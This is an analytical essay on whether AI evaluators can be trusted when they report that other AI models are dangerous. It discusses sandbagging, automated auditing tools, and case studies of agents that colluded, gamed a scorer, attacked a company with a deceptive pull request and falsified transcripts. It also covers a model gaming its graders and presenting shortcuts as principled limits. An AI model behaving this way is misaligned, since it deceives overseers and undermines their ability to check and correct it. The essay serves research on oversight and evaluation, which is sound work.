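# Who Can Certify an AI's Claim That Another AI Is Dangerous

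## What a claim of danger says, and why people depend on AI to make it

AI safety evaluation tests artificial intelligence systems for their potential to do serious harm. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own systems, and outside bodies test them too, including the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the nonprofit METR. The results affect whether a company releases a system, to whom, and with what protections. Until recently, people wrote most of the tests and read most of the answers. AI systems now do much of both, so a report that one AI system is dangerous often comes from another.

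*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, uses "model" for the program that turns inputs into outputs, usually produced by automated learning from data. A "system" is one or more models plus surrounding parts, such as a user interface or a content filter. An "agent" is an AI that plans and acts over many steps, writing files, running commands and using the web. Each test run of an agent produces a transcript. According to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a transcript typically contains dozens of pages, including the task instruction, the agent's commentary and its calls to software tools. Some transcripts also include the model's written reasoning. The system under examination is the target, and an AI system that reports on it is the evaluator.

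Suppose a company wants to release a new model, B. B did badly on tests of whether it can break into a computer network unaided, which would normally count in favour of releasing it. But a second AI system, A, has analysed the test records and reports that B can carry out such an attack and hides this by deliberately scoring low. A few people must now decide whether to release B. They have the report but cannot repeat A's analysis, because they don't have the months it would take and most of them lack the training.

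Researchers call what A alleges sandbagging, and they have run exercises in detecting it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team had to identify the sandbagging models in a group that also included harmless ones, and to state how confident it was about each model on each test. Botched training, such as a shallow attempt to remove dangerous knowledge, could make a model conceal what it can do without anything like a plan. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) shows what form A's report might take. It reproduces the instructions for one AI auditor, which has to view every transcript from earlier audits, investigate further, and then deliver its key findings, a summary of the evidence and a risk level. The people deciding about B would get perhaps a page or two, based on far more text than they will ever read.

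### Four kinds of danger claim

"B is dangerous" could mean that B can do harm, that it tends to, that it already has, or that the protections around it would fail. Each of these claims requires different evidence, and who is in a position to get that evidence also differs.

A claim of ability is true if B can do the harmful thing under conditions that someone could realistically arrange: the right instructions, suitable tools, many attempts, and perhaps some extra training. Anyone with access to B and enough skill could observe it, and one clear success proves the claim. Failure proves much less, because the tester may have asked in the wrong way. The Singapore Consensus concedes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst possible. Testers narrow this gap by examining a "helpful-only" version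 of a model, which lacks the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. Anthropic did this when it tested Claude Opus 5's ability to run influence campaigns. The helpful-only version fell well short of what running one autonomously would take, and the fully trained model refused the tasks. Only the helpful-only result is evidence about ability, because the refusals don't show what the model could do if someone got round them.

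Tendency (often called "propensity" in the literature) is what B would actually do, and how often, in the situations it meets in use. It cannot be inferred from ability alone. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured traits as mild as risk aversion and a preference between red and blue, and found that systems with similar abilities still performed differently, in predictable ways, when those traits differed. Testers cannot observe a tendency directly. They can only watch a sample of behaviour and hope that it resembles real use, which it may not, because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. The Singapore Consensus recounts that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found so many remarks about being tested in the output of Claude 4.6 that it concluded its own tests could not offer reliable evidence of the model's alignment (whether its behaviour matches what people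 intend). Looking inside the model might avoid the problem, but *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) judges that researchers do not yet understand model internals well enough for a rigorous safety evaluation. Testers therefore try to make their simulations more realistic. AISI used simulations to reach its September 2026 finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks by way of software that others install) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

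An incident claim is about past events, such as whether a particular agent ran certain commands on a certain day. The people who can observe this are those who hold the logs, usually the developer. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent knowingly exceeded its task and took steps to avoid detection or hide what it had done. In none of the listed cases did an agent effectively disable its monitors or erase the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all if anyone had applied it. Outsiders need a lot of help to establish what happened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the means to run the models themselves and reproduce the behaviour. Reproducing the behaviour goes beyond establishing what happened,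 because whether the agent would do it again is a question about its tendencies.

The remaining question is whether the safeguards are adequate. These include filters, monitors, limits on access, and the habits of the staff who read the alerts. They are adequate if they would stop the harm, given what B can do and what people will try. This is a claim about attempts that mostly have not happened yet, and it stays unproven however many attacks fail, because one success would refute it. Safeguards also have a poor record. The Singapore Consensus cites a competition that found more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems in commercial use. Judging safeguards well requires both people who attack them and people who know the company from the inside, who are seldom the same people.

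An overall verdict needs several of these claims. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against efforts to shut it down.

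A's claim about B also combines a claim about ability (B can break into a network) with one about tendency (B does worse on tests than it could). The ability claim is simple to test, at least in outline, by getting B to break into a network once. The tendency claim is harder to test because a weak model, a badly questioned model and a sandbagging model can all produce the same low score.

### How one model examines another

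Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a free tool for this work. A researcher writes a short instruction in ordinary English. In one published example, the target model works on a patient's case in a hospital, where it can find a memo revealing that the administrators shut down systems that favour expensive treatments, and a file that could switch off the monitoring. An auditor model follows the instruction and supplies everything the target will see: the user's messages, the documents and the faked tool output. If the target refuses something, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 default dimensions, such as deception of the user and self-preservation. The judge has to quote the relevant passages before summarising them, because Anthropic noticed that it invented fewer details that way. People read the transcripts with the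 most interesting scores.

An evaluator can also skip the conversation and read existing transcripts, which can show, for instance, whether a model misreports its progress. AISI and the nonprofit Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout for this purpose. It runs "scanners", small functions that each look for one thing, over thousands of transcripts in parallel.

People rely on AI to read transcripts mostly because there are too many for people to read. For Petri's launch, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 instructions with five auditors, producing 555 transcripts per model and 7,770 in total. Five judges scored each one. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts in a single case study. If each were 24 pages long and a person read a page in two minutes, reading them all would take over 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, not counting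 time to think about them.

The other reason people depend on AI is that these claims are hard to judge. Someone who is not a security researcher cannot tell whether B's failed attack was a near miss, a beginner's mistake or a feigned one. Even specialists delegate. When Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, they relied heavily on AI agents that they called "often-unreliable" (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and one of its safety reports has a section headed "Claude's review of this assessment".

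The evaluators have quirks that a reader of their reports would not guess. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave a Petri auditor an outside codebase, and in some cases the auditor then elicited less of the behaviour it was looking for. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), two models re-read 893 audit transcripts to rate how the auditor had behaved. Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of them, about one in seven, and GPT-5.6 Sol declined 9. Most of Opus 5's refusals concerned weapons and hacking, where a rating would be most useful.

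### Relying on results that nobody can check alone

People relied on others in this way long before AI. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) asked how a person can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it. His main case was an experiment on short-lived "charmed" particles. The article reporting it was three and a half pages long and had 99 authors. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. The team then examined more than two million photographs to isolate 47 events. No one person could have done all this, and many of the authors would not have known how a given number in their own article was obtained.

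Hardwig argued that a layman's belief is rational if the layman has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons to believe it. The layman's reasons are about the expert, namely that she has conducted a sustained and systematic inquiry. He can check on her only by asking other experts, which lengthens the chain of experts and leaves him just as dependent. The chain has to end in someone who has the evidence. Scientists are laymen to one another in the same way, since they rarely repeat each other's experiments. Hardwig did allow the layman some grounds for refusing to defer, chiefly that the expert has an interest in the outcome, is acting in bad faith or is covering for colleagues.

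Hardwig's view that the layman's reasons are not evidence for the claim itself is contentious. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi 2007) calls "striking" his remark that he believes many things without possessing any evidence for them. Most people would say that an expert's word is evidence. If it is not, then a physicist who relies on a colleague has no evidence to pass on either, and it is hard to see how a claim stays justified as it passes from one person to the next. The people deciding about B need to know whether A's report gives them a reason to believe its claim, and how good a reason, but they can leave open whether to call that reason evidence.

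Hardwig's formula does fit their case, since they have good reason to believe A if they have good reason to think that A made a competent inquiry. But they mostly lack what gives physicists such reasons. Each number in the physics article came from someone who understood it, even though nobody understood them all. If only A has read the transcripts, there may be no person who understands the evidence for its claim. Hardwig also thought that bias matters less among peers, because peers detect it in each other. A's nearest peers are other AI models, possibly from the same developer. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the evaluators in that assessment came largely from the target's own model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

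A may also be acting in bad faith, or whatever the equivalent is in a machine. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a model that hides a dangerous capability on a test from a model that holds back effort on safety work, such as security review or monitoring. When A accuses B of hiding a capability, A is itself doing safety work and could be holding back on it. B may also behave differently when it is being tested, unlike a charmed particle, which decays in the same way whether or not it is in an experiment.

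A is a better source than the physicists in one respect, because people can test it in ways they couldn't test 99 professors. Anyone with access can run A again on the same transcripts, or give it a thousand cases whose answers they already know and count its mistakes.

### Trust, verification and certification

The people deciding about B could trust A's report, meaning that they act on it without checking. They could verify all or part of the claim by a procedure that does not assume A is right, such as giving a security expert access to B and having her try to get B to produce the attack. (The Singapore Consensus uses "verification" more narrowly, as engineers do, for showing that a system meets its specification.) Or they could look for a certificate, a public statement by an accountable body that others may rely on the claim without checking it themselves.

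Verification and certification can happen separately. A lone researcher who gets B to break into a practice network has verified that B has the ability, but this isn't certification because no accountable body stands behind the statement. An agency that signs off on A's report after reading the summary has certified it without verifying it. Anyone who relies on a certificate still has to trust the certifier in place of A.

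Asking who can certify A's claim raises several questions, including who is able to check it and who is entitled to vouch for it. Checking it takes expertise, time, and access to B and the transcripts. The developer has the most of these, whereas outside evaluators often get two weeks' notice or less, as one of them says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Being entitled to vouch for the claim means having a mandate to do so and having to answer for mistakes. The developer's engineers may know B better than anyone else and still be the wrong people to vouch for the claim, since their employer profits from the release.

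People can accept the word of a body that has checked nothing and overlook one that has done the work. Anthropic handed the development of Petri to Meridian Labs so that people across the industry would see its results as "neutral and credible", even though anyone could already inspect and run the tool.

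## Two safety assessments in which AI reported on AI

Two assessments from 2026 show how much checking people manage when they have a deadline and too much to read. In one, three outside investigators used an OpenAI model to reconstruct an attack in which copies of the same model had taken part. In the other, Anthropic had its existing models test a new one, then had one of them review Anthropic's write-up of the results. Both teams published an unusual amount about how they worked, including what went wrong. It would be unfair to hold this openness against them because it makes their faults easier to find than those of teams that disclose less.

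### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Each exercise gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to obtain a secret string called a flag. A scorer then decides whether the agent has passed. By accident, perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises cannot be solved in the intended way.

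OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that most of the messages were about ways to cheat. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. Most of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

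Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and published on 26 August. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). A single transcript of two million tokens is about 1.5 million words, which would take a fast reader about a hundred hours.

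So the investigators delegated the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed trees of sub-agents. Their main tool was what they called a sweep, in which Sol went through every transcript in chunks, looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans. It listed the relevant entries, explained each one, and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another Sol agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the others, looked further into some transcripts, and wrote overall conclusions. The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set. Before a person saw a finding such as "agents hardly ever considered alerting a human", Sol had therefore both selected the entries behind it and summarised them.

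Sol was the obvious choice because OpenAI supplied it free and switched off the filters that had at first stopped it from working on hacking material. By the last visit, the team could process 400 million tokens a minute. But Sol was one of the two models under investigation. Using another developer's model would have avoided this problem, though OpenAI would presumably have had to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor.

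### The terms of access

OpenAI paid no fee, in line with METR's standard policy. It did provide free credits for running its models, of which the investigators estimate they used about $400,000 worth. Under the agreement, they could describe the general scope and terms of their work, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. The private version of the report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

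OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators corrected mistakes and changed emphasis and tone in response. While drafting and negotiating redactions, they were conscious that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They admit that this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. An evaluator's independence depends partly on terms like these, which the investigators disclosed.

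The report's limited scope restricts what it can support just as much. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The agreed questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the breach went, whether OpenAI's own investigation was any good, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also could not question the internal model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it. The report is mostly an incident claim, an account of what the agents did over about a week and the reasons they wrote down at the time, so it provides little evidence about what such agents would do next.

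### What went wrong with the analysis

Some of the errors were ordinary. An analysis agent missed a large amount of the data while making an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another agent made up differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them. The investigators asked one agent to search for anything interesting. It found some real conflicts among the attackers, but many of its claims proved unfounded when the investigators looked more closely.

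Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote afterwards that the output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, and sometimes very hard to understand. He half-jokingly called the effort a "slop-vestigation", after the slang term "slop" for careless AI output.

Spot checks were of limited help. The agents' messages to each other were nearly unreadable without a lot of context. The investigators had brought in AI because there was too much to read, but the analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages of their own, often without highlighting what mattered most. The agents under study had also falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts. An early sweep for deception missed this, and the investigators learned of it only on their third visit.

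A recount can expose a missing chunk of data, but Wijk and colleagues also describe a fault that is harder to catch. Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They worry that the stories it selected made the attackers look more honest, or more impressive and better organised, than they were.

### The malicious draft request

In one episode, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to open a malicious draft pull request in a private Hugging Face repository. A pull request proposes a change to shared code, which the owners can review before accepting, and marking it as a draft signals that the work isn't finished. The agent labelled the change as diagnostics and added a note saying it was temporary and asking people not to merge it. An engineer who glanced at it would have taken it for routine maintenance.

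The analysis agent that wrote up this episode did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive, and the investigators judged its account "substantially misleading". They had another analysis agent review the case, and it thought the original write-up might have *overstated* the problem. It argued that the attacking agent had obtained approval from the message board and that, as far as that agent knew, the repository's owner might have approved too. But the message board consisted of the other agents, hundreds of which were taking part in the attack, so their approval was a poor excuse.

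The investigators did not think that either analysis agent had straightforwardly lied, and they had no specific evidence that either had played the matter down on purpose. Someone who compared the write-up with the transcript sentence by sentence might have found nothing to correct. But the write-up omitted the one judgement a reader needed, that this was an attempt to fool people at Hugging Face. The investigators could supply that judgement because they knew what the agent had done, but they usually relied on Sol's write-ups to decide which passages to examine.

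It also bears on one of the report's main conclusions, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In a summary for Redwood, Greenblatt cites a malicious pull request with a misleading description as representative of the most severe cases the team found. If Sol could describe such a case without conveying that it was deceptive, it may have missed similar cases. In another transcript, an agent considered switching to a method that would be "less suspicious". An analysis agent argued that this wasn't very concerning because the agent meant less suspicious to an automated filter. That may be right, but it is again Sol's interpretation. The investigators say that their sweeps cannot rule out stronger examples, especially if there were only a few.

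Sol could have done all of this without bad intentions. It may have a habit of adopting a text's framing when summarising it, which would be harmless with a product manual.

### Could the analysing model have been lying?

The investigators say their analysis was not robust to this possibility. Sol had cooperated extensively with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and they thought that giving it these transcripts might make it think of colluding with other agents. They "cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied" or deliberately misled them in some of its analysis. They noticed no specific case of lying, but they are not confident that they would have.

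Greenblatt adds that they had no strong reason to believe that the models helping them would try to sabotage the investigation. This is consistent with the report, since he is judging how likely deception was, while the report describes how well the team could have detected it. But the investigation therefore rests in part on an opinion about Sol's aims that the team had no good way to test. Someone who thought worse of Sol than Greenblatt does could reasonably discount the findings that depend most on Sol's judgement.

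Wijk and colleagues say that a similar investigation in the time available would have been completely infeasible without AI, which seems right given the reading times above. But they think a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the AI's errors and written far more useful reports. So they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

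If a few people had instead read a few dozen transcripts, they would have understood those transcripts better, but they could easily have missed the large cooperative projects, which are visible only when one connects messages across hundreds of agents. Even with AI help, the investigators did not see that structure until the third visit, and Greenblatt says they reached a decent understanding of much of it only on the final day.

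His main conclusion is that researchers have no good way to oversee large groups of agents. Analysis agents about as capable as the attackers weren't enough, because each could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts and had trouble getting useful work out of its sub-agents. He believes incidents are becoming harder to understand faster than AI is getting better at explaining them, but he gives no measurements, so this is the impression of a well-placed participant. He names several conditions that helped this time but may not last, including that the attackers reasoned in ordinary language and were not generally much more capable than people.

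### The Claude Opus 4.8 system card

A system card is a developer's published report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May and has almost 250 pages, about 70 of which are the alignment assessment. In that assessment, Anthropic concludes that Opus 4.8 behaves better than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on most measures, and about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic regards as its best-aligned. This is mostly a claim about tendency, and largely an all-clear, meaning that the evaluators did not find the danger they were looking for.

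The main part of the assessment is an automated audit, which works much like Petri but on a larger scale. Anthropic starts from about 1,300 scenario descriptions, most written by hand. In some, a user wants help with something harmful. Others give the target a chance to misbehave on its own initiative, and still others are everyday tasks. Two investigator models each work through the list, for about 2,600 sessions per model tested. One investigator was Mythos Preview. The other was a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7, chosen because Anthropic expected it to be especially good at drawing out misuse.

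An investigator has much the same powers as a Petri auditor. For instance, it can write part of the target's side of the conversation to see whether the target continues in the same way. It can also rewind or start again, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. In some sessions the target gets a real, isolated computer, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's internal code or the opening of a real work session. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic added 23 scenarios built from real sessions that offered particularly good opportunities to undermine the company and its safety work. An automated screening process picked those out too.

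A separate judge model then reads each session and scores the target on several dozen dimensions, such as helping with fraud, misleading the user, or ignoring explicit constraints. The charts in the card show the average scores, on a scale that goes up to 10. Even without elaborate trickery, Opus 4.8 occasionally went along with extreme requests, including giving substantial help to simulated users who wanted to develop biological weapons. Anthropic says it relies on safeguards outside the model to deal with these cases.

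The two investigators generally agreed. Switching from one to the other would never have turned a significant result in favour of one model into a significant result against it. This is a useful check on whether the results depend on who asks the questions, although both investigators come from the target's own model family. It is less informative about the marking, because Anthropic doesn't name the judge model in its description of the audit and, according to the chart captions, both investigators scored the sessions as well as conducting them. Readers therefore can't tell whether there was one marker or several.

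AI also did much of the remaining reading. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from Opus 4.8's training, and tools based on Opus 4.7 summarised them and assessed every summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Researchers then reviewed summaries and related transcripts. The finding from this process that worried Anthropic most was that, in about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated about how to satisfy whatever would be grading it, in ways that departed from the task's stated purpose. Anthropic says the model may be prioritising the appearance of success over actual success.

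That is uncomfortable in an assessment where the grader is usually another model. Monitoring of Anthropic's internal use found a rare case in which Opus 4.8 tried to get past an AI grader by controlling what the grader saw.

### A model reviews the assessment

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment assessment and asked whether the draft was a fair account. Anthropic calls this an experimental source of additional assurance. Mythos Preview could direct sub-agents and had access to many of Anthropic's internal Slack channels, which contained the vast majority of the staff's discussions about the assessment.

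In the instructions, which the card reproduces, Anthropic asked the model to compare the draft with those discussions and say whether the draft misrepresented anything material or left out important staff concerns. Anthropic wanted high-level points and told the model not to bother with typos. It explained that it would not publish competitively sensitive information, details that might help people misuse the model, or claims it couldn't substantiate, but otherwise preferred to be as transparent as possible. It also asked for a short summary of the model's opinion that it could print under the same constraints.

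Mythos Preview called the draft "broadly accurate and candid". It found no false statements and no evidence of omissions made in bad faith. Its most serious criticism concerned the draft's conclusion that the speculation about graders had not affected Opus 4.8's outward behavior. Anthropic had no test designed to detect "training-gaming" (roughly, tailoring behavior to the training process to get a good score), and Mythos Preview thought the draft should acknowledge this more clearly.

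It also noted that Opus 4.8 sometimes stopped work early and presented this as a principled limitation, while evidence from inside the model reportedly suggested some awareness that it was taking a shortcut. It said the draft covered these matters in separate places without properly connecting them, and recommended that the authors confirm that a claim about transcripts from late in training was based on a check of the version Anthropic was about to release.

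Anthropic replied in one sentence that it considered Mythos Preview's review broadly reasonable and agreed that it would ideally report better measurements of training-gaming. It did not address the other criticisms. The published key findings still state that in practice the trend "did not translate to more unwanted outward behavior". Anthropic's main grounds for this are that concerning behaviour was less common than in earlier models across training and a wide range of tests. But a model that was good at working out what graders want might also look good on those tests, so they do not fill the gap that Mythos Preview identified.

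The favourable part of Mythos Preview's verdict rests on a comparison of Anthropic's draft with what Anthropic's staff had been telling one another, not on tests of Opus 4.8. This comparison is useful because it could reveal that the company knew of a problem and kept quiet about it, which outsiders have few other ways to discover. But if the staff had all overlooked a problem, the draft would still have matched their discussions. Mythos Preview was also partly reviewing its own work, since it had conducted half of the sessions in the audit and was the model with which the card kept comparing Opus 4.8.

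Anthropic also reports that, unless told not to, Claude found its earlier review of the corresponding section of the Opus 4.7 card and produced a very similar one instead of working from scratch. The result could have looked like a careful opinion on the new assessment while mostly repeating an opinion on the old one. Anthropic says it addressed this with a note that asked the model to avoid discussion of previous reviews and listed places where it might come across them.

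Anthropic continued the practice in the card for Claude Sonnet 5 and in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. Both include a section with the same heading, "Claude's review of this assessment".

### What people checked, and what they took on the AI's word

The best-checked facts about the Hugging Face attack concern the completeness and timing of the records. OpenAI originally supplied about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of intrusion. To check how much these covered, Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to trace them to the agents that wrote them. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack to an agent in their set, and they reported this limitation in their draft. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and invited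 them back to work on a much larger collection.

In the final set, analysis agents found the exact action behind 93 of 100 sampled messages and the probable author of six more. This was still Sol's work, but it is easy to confirm by checking whether the transcript contains the message at the cited point.

Timing was a similar case. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so analysis agents helped devise a way to estimate the times. The investigators tested the method by hiding known times and seeing how closely it could reproduce them. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, though a few estimates were off by much more, in one case by about nine hours. The investigators also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, and their estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. Nobody had to trust Sol for this, because the investigators could compare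 its results with the right answers.

The investigators had nothing comparable for the attackers' motives. Analysis agents tagged the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack, and found that 97 were interested in the scorer. The investigators say they had no time to inspect these tags in detail. The figure of about 700 attackers also comes from one of Sol's sweeps. The investigators read many messages and selected parts of many transcripts themselves, questioned nine OpenAI researchers, and tried to check the most important claims by hand. But an analysis agent had usually chosen the passages they read. They didn't have time to read and use much of what Sol wrote in its sweeps on large joint projects and on how the agents organised themselves into teams, so they neither checked nor relied on that part of the thousand pages.

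Sol searched for agents that had considered alerting a human and flagged ten cases. Some were false alarms, which left between three and six, and none of the agents in those cases went on to contact anyone. A person can check the ten flagged passages, but finding any that Sol missed would require reading everything. Readers can therefore usually verify a claim that something happened by looking at a passage, but they have to rely on Sol's thoroughness and honesty for a claim that something hardly ever happened.

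For Opus 4.8, people wrote most of the scenarios, and Anthropic says experts manually inspected "hundreds or thousands" of transcripts. The whole assessment took more than a hundred hours of expert time. These figures are loose, but a hundred hours spent only on reading a thousand transcripts would allow six minutes for each. Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands of transcripts for its targeted tests, so perhaps one in a hundred had a human reader. AI markers therefore gave almost all the scores in the charts, and the description of the audit gives no figure for how often human readers agreed with them. UK AISI and the company Andon Labs also ran their own tests, which provide some evidence from outside Anthropic.

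The staff could check the criticisms in Mythos Preview's review, because they knew whether they had a test for training-gaming. They could also judge its statement that nobody had left anything out in bad faith, probably better than it could, but their own conduct was under review. Readers outside the company have the final version of the draft and one paragraph from the reviewer, but not the Slack messages or a record of which ones Mythos Preview read.

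## Is an AI's report testimony or an instrument reading?

Mythos Preview called the Opus 4.8 draft "broadly accurate and candid". If one of Anthropic's staff had said this, a reader could ask whether she knew enough to judge and whether she was being honest, and could complain to her if she turned out to be wrong. People judge a thermometer only by how its readings have compared with the true temperature. An AI evaluator writes sentences as a person does, but it is also a machine that people built and can test, so it isn't obvious which way to judge it.

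Whether an AI's report is testimony or an instrument reading affects what evidence people need before trusting it. According to Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, philosophers usually hold that a trustworthy speaker must be competent and sincere. For instruments, Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, uses two conditions from the philosopher Ernest Sosa. The instrument must be reliable in the situation where someone uses it, and the user must have some ground for assuming so, such as having seen it give good results many times. Neither condition requires sincerity. So if A, the evaluator that accuses the new model B of hiding its ability to break into networks, is a speaker, the people deciding about B need grounds for thinking A is honest, whereas A's track record is apparently enough if A is an instrument.

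### Why believe what anyone says

Philosophers have long disagreed about what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker. David Hume thought testimony indispensable, but philosophers also usually trace reductionism to him, the view that testimony gets its authority from elsewhere. *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) defines reductionism as requiring a hearer to have positive reasons, from something other than testimony, such as her own experience, to think the speaker reliable. She must also have no evidence that the claim is false.

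Anti-reductionists, including Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid and more recently C. A. J. Coady, hold that testimony justifies belief in its own right. In an example from The Conversation, someone says it is raining. A reductionist needs a reason to think the speaker would know, perhaps that he has just been outside, while an anti-reductionist may believe him unless something suggests he is wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists an argument for anti-reductionism that hearers have too little evidence of their own to meet the reductionist's demand. Nobody has checked more than a tiny fraction of what others have told them. Coady also argued, roughly, that if people's reports were mostly false, nobody could have learned what their words meant.

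Neither argument gives much reason to trust A by default. A language model learns its words from human writing, so people would understand A even if everything it reported about other models were false. The reductionist's demand is also easier to meet for A than for a stranger, because people can test A and keep a record of its mistakes.

A hearer might still manage without such a record if she were good at spotting false reports. Iizuka gives a simple model of this. Let *a* be the proportion of the AI's statements that are true, and *b* the probability that the hearer judges a statement correctly, accepting it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The probability that a statement she accepts is true is then

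ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

With *a* at 60% and *b* at 90%, the formula gives about 93%, so a discerning hearer can form reliable beliefs from a mediocre source. But if she does no better than a coin toss, *b* is 50% and the formula reduces to *a*. Most people deciding about B are close to that position because they lack the training to judge A's analysis, so they need to know how reliable A is.

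### The speaker's guarantee

Being told something seems to give people something that reductionists and anti-reductionists both leave out. In *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, Hinchman (2005) imagines a man who looks as if he needs to know the time, and a woman who tells him it is noon. If he doesn't think this gives him any reason to believe it, he slights her. If he had overheard her telling someone else, he could ignore it without slighting anyone. She would also have no grounds for complaint if he doubted only her watch, having seen her bang it against a lamp post.

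Hinchman explains that to tell someone something is to invite his trust. The woman means her hearer to be entitled to believe her simply because he understands what she is doing, without needing evidence that she is reliable. In return, she accepts that he may later ask her to back up what she told him, and may blame her for misleading him if she can't. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, likewise holds that a speaker openly assumes responsibility for the truth of her statement, and that this gives her hearer a reason to believe it that is different in kind from ordinary evidence. Philosophers call this the assurance view.

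Liars give guarantees too, so Álvarez and Espinosa ask why an assurance should make a claim any more likely to be true. They draw their answer from Paul Faulkner. A speaker who knows that someone depends on her has a reason to be honest, because a person known to be untruthful loses her reputation and much that goes with it. On this account, the guarantee is evidence because the speaker would suffer if it proved empty, but it is hard to see what A would suffer.

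### The argument that an AI cannot testify

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, identifies three reasons that philosophers give for denying that machines testify. Machines have no intentions, nobody can hold them responsible, and people can rely on them but not trust them, since a machine can disappoint its user but cannot betray him. The third reason depends largely on the other two, so the argument comes down to this:

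1. To testify, a speaker must intend to tell someone something and must be answerable for its truth. (Some philosophers require only one of these.)
2. An AI system intends nothing and answers for nothing.
3. So an AI system's report is not testimony.

Elizabeth Fricker relies on something like the first premise when she calls automated announcements at railway stations "fake testimony". Freiman mentions Sylvia Plath's diaries as a counterexample to the requirement of intention, since people learn things from them although she didn't write them for strangers to read. Jennifer Lackey accordingly allows that a communication can be testimony if the hearer reasonably takes it to convey information, whatever the speaker intended. This seems to include A's report, but Lackey also says that testimonial beliefs come from persons. The diaries also don't help the case for machine testimony very much,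 because Plath meant what she wrote.

Christopher Green's account of testimony leaves out the speaker's state of mind. As Freiman (2023) explains in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, Green counts a machine's output as testimony if the resulting belief has the same content and standing as one based on a person's word, and the hearer forms it using the same abilities and with the same experience. Freiman objects that this would credit machines with intentions and responsibility, but Green could deny that testimony requires them. A bigger drawback here is that Green's test concerns the hearer, while the people deciding about B are mostly worried about what A is doing.

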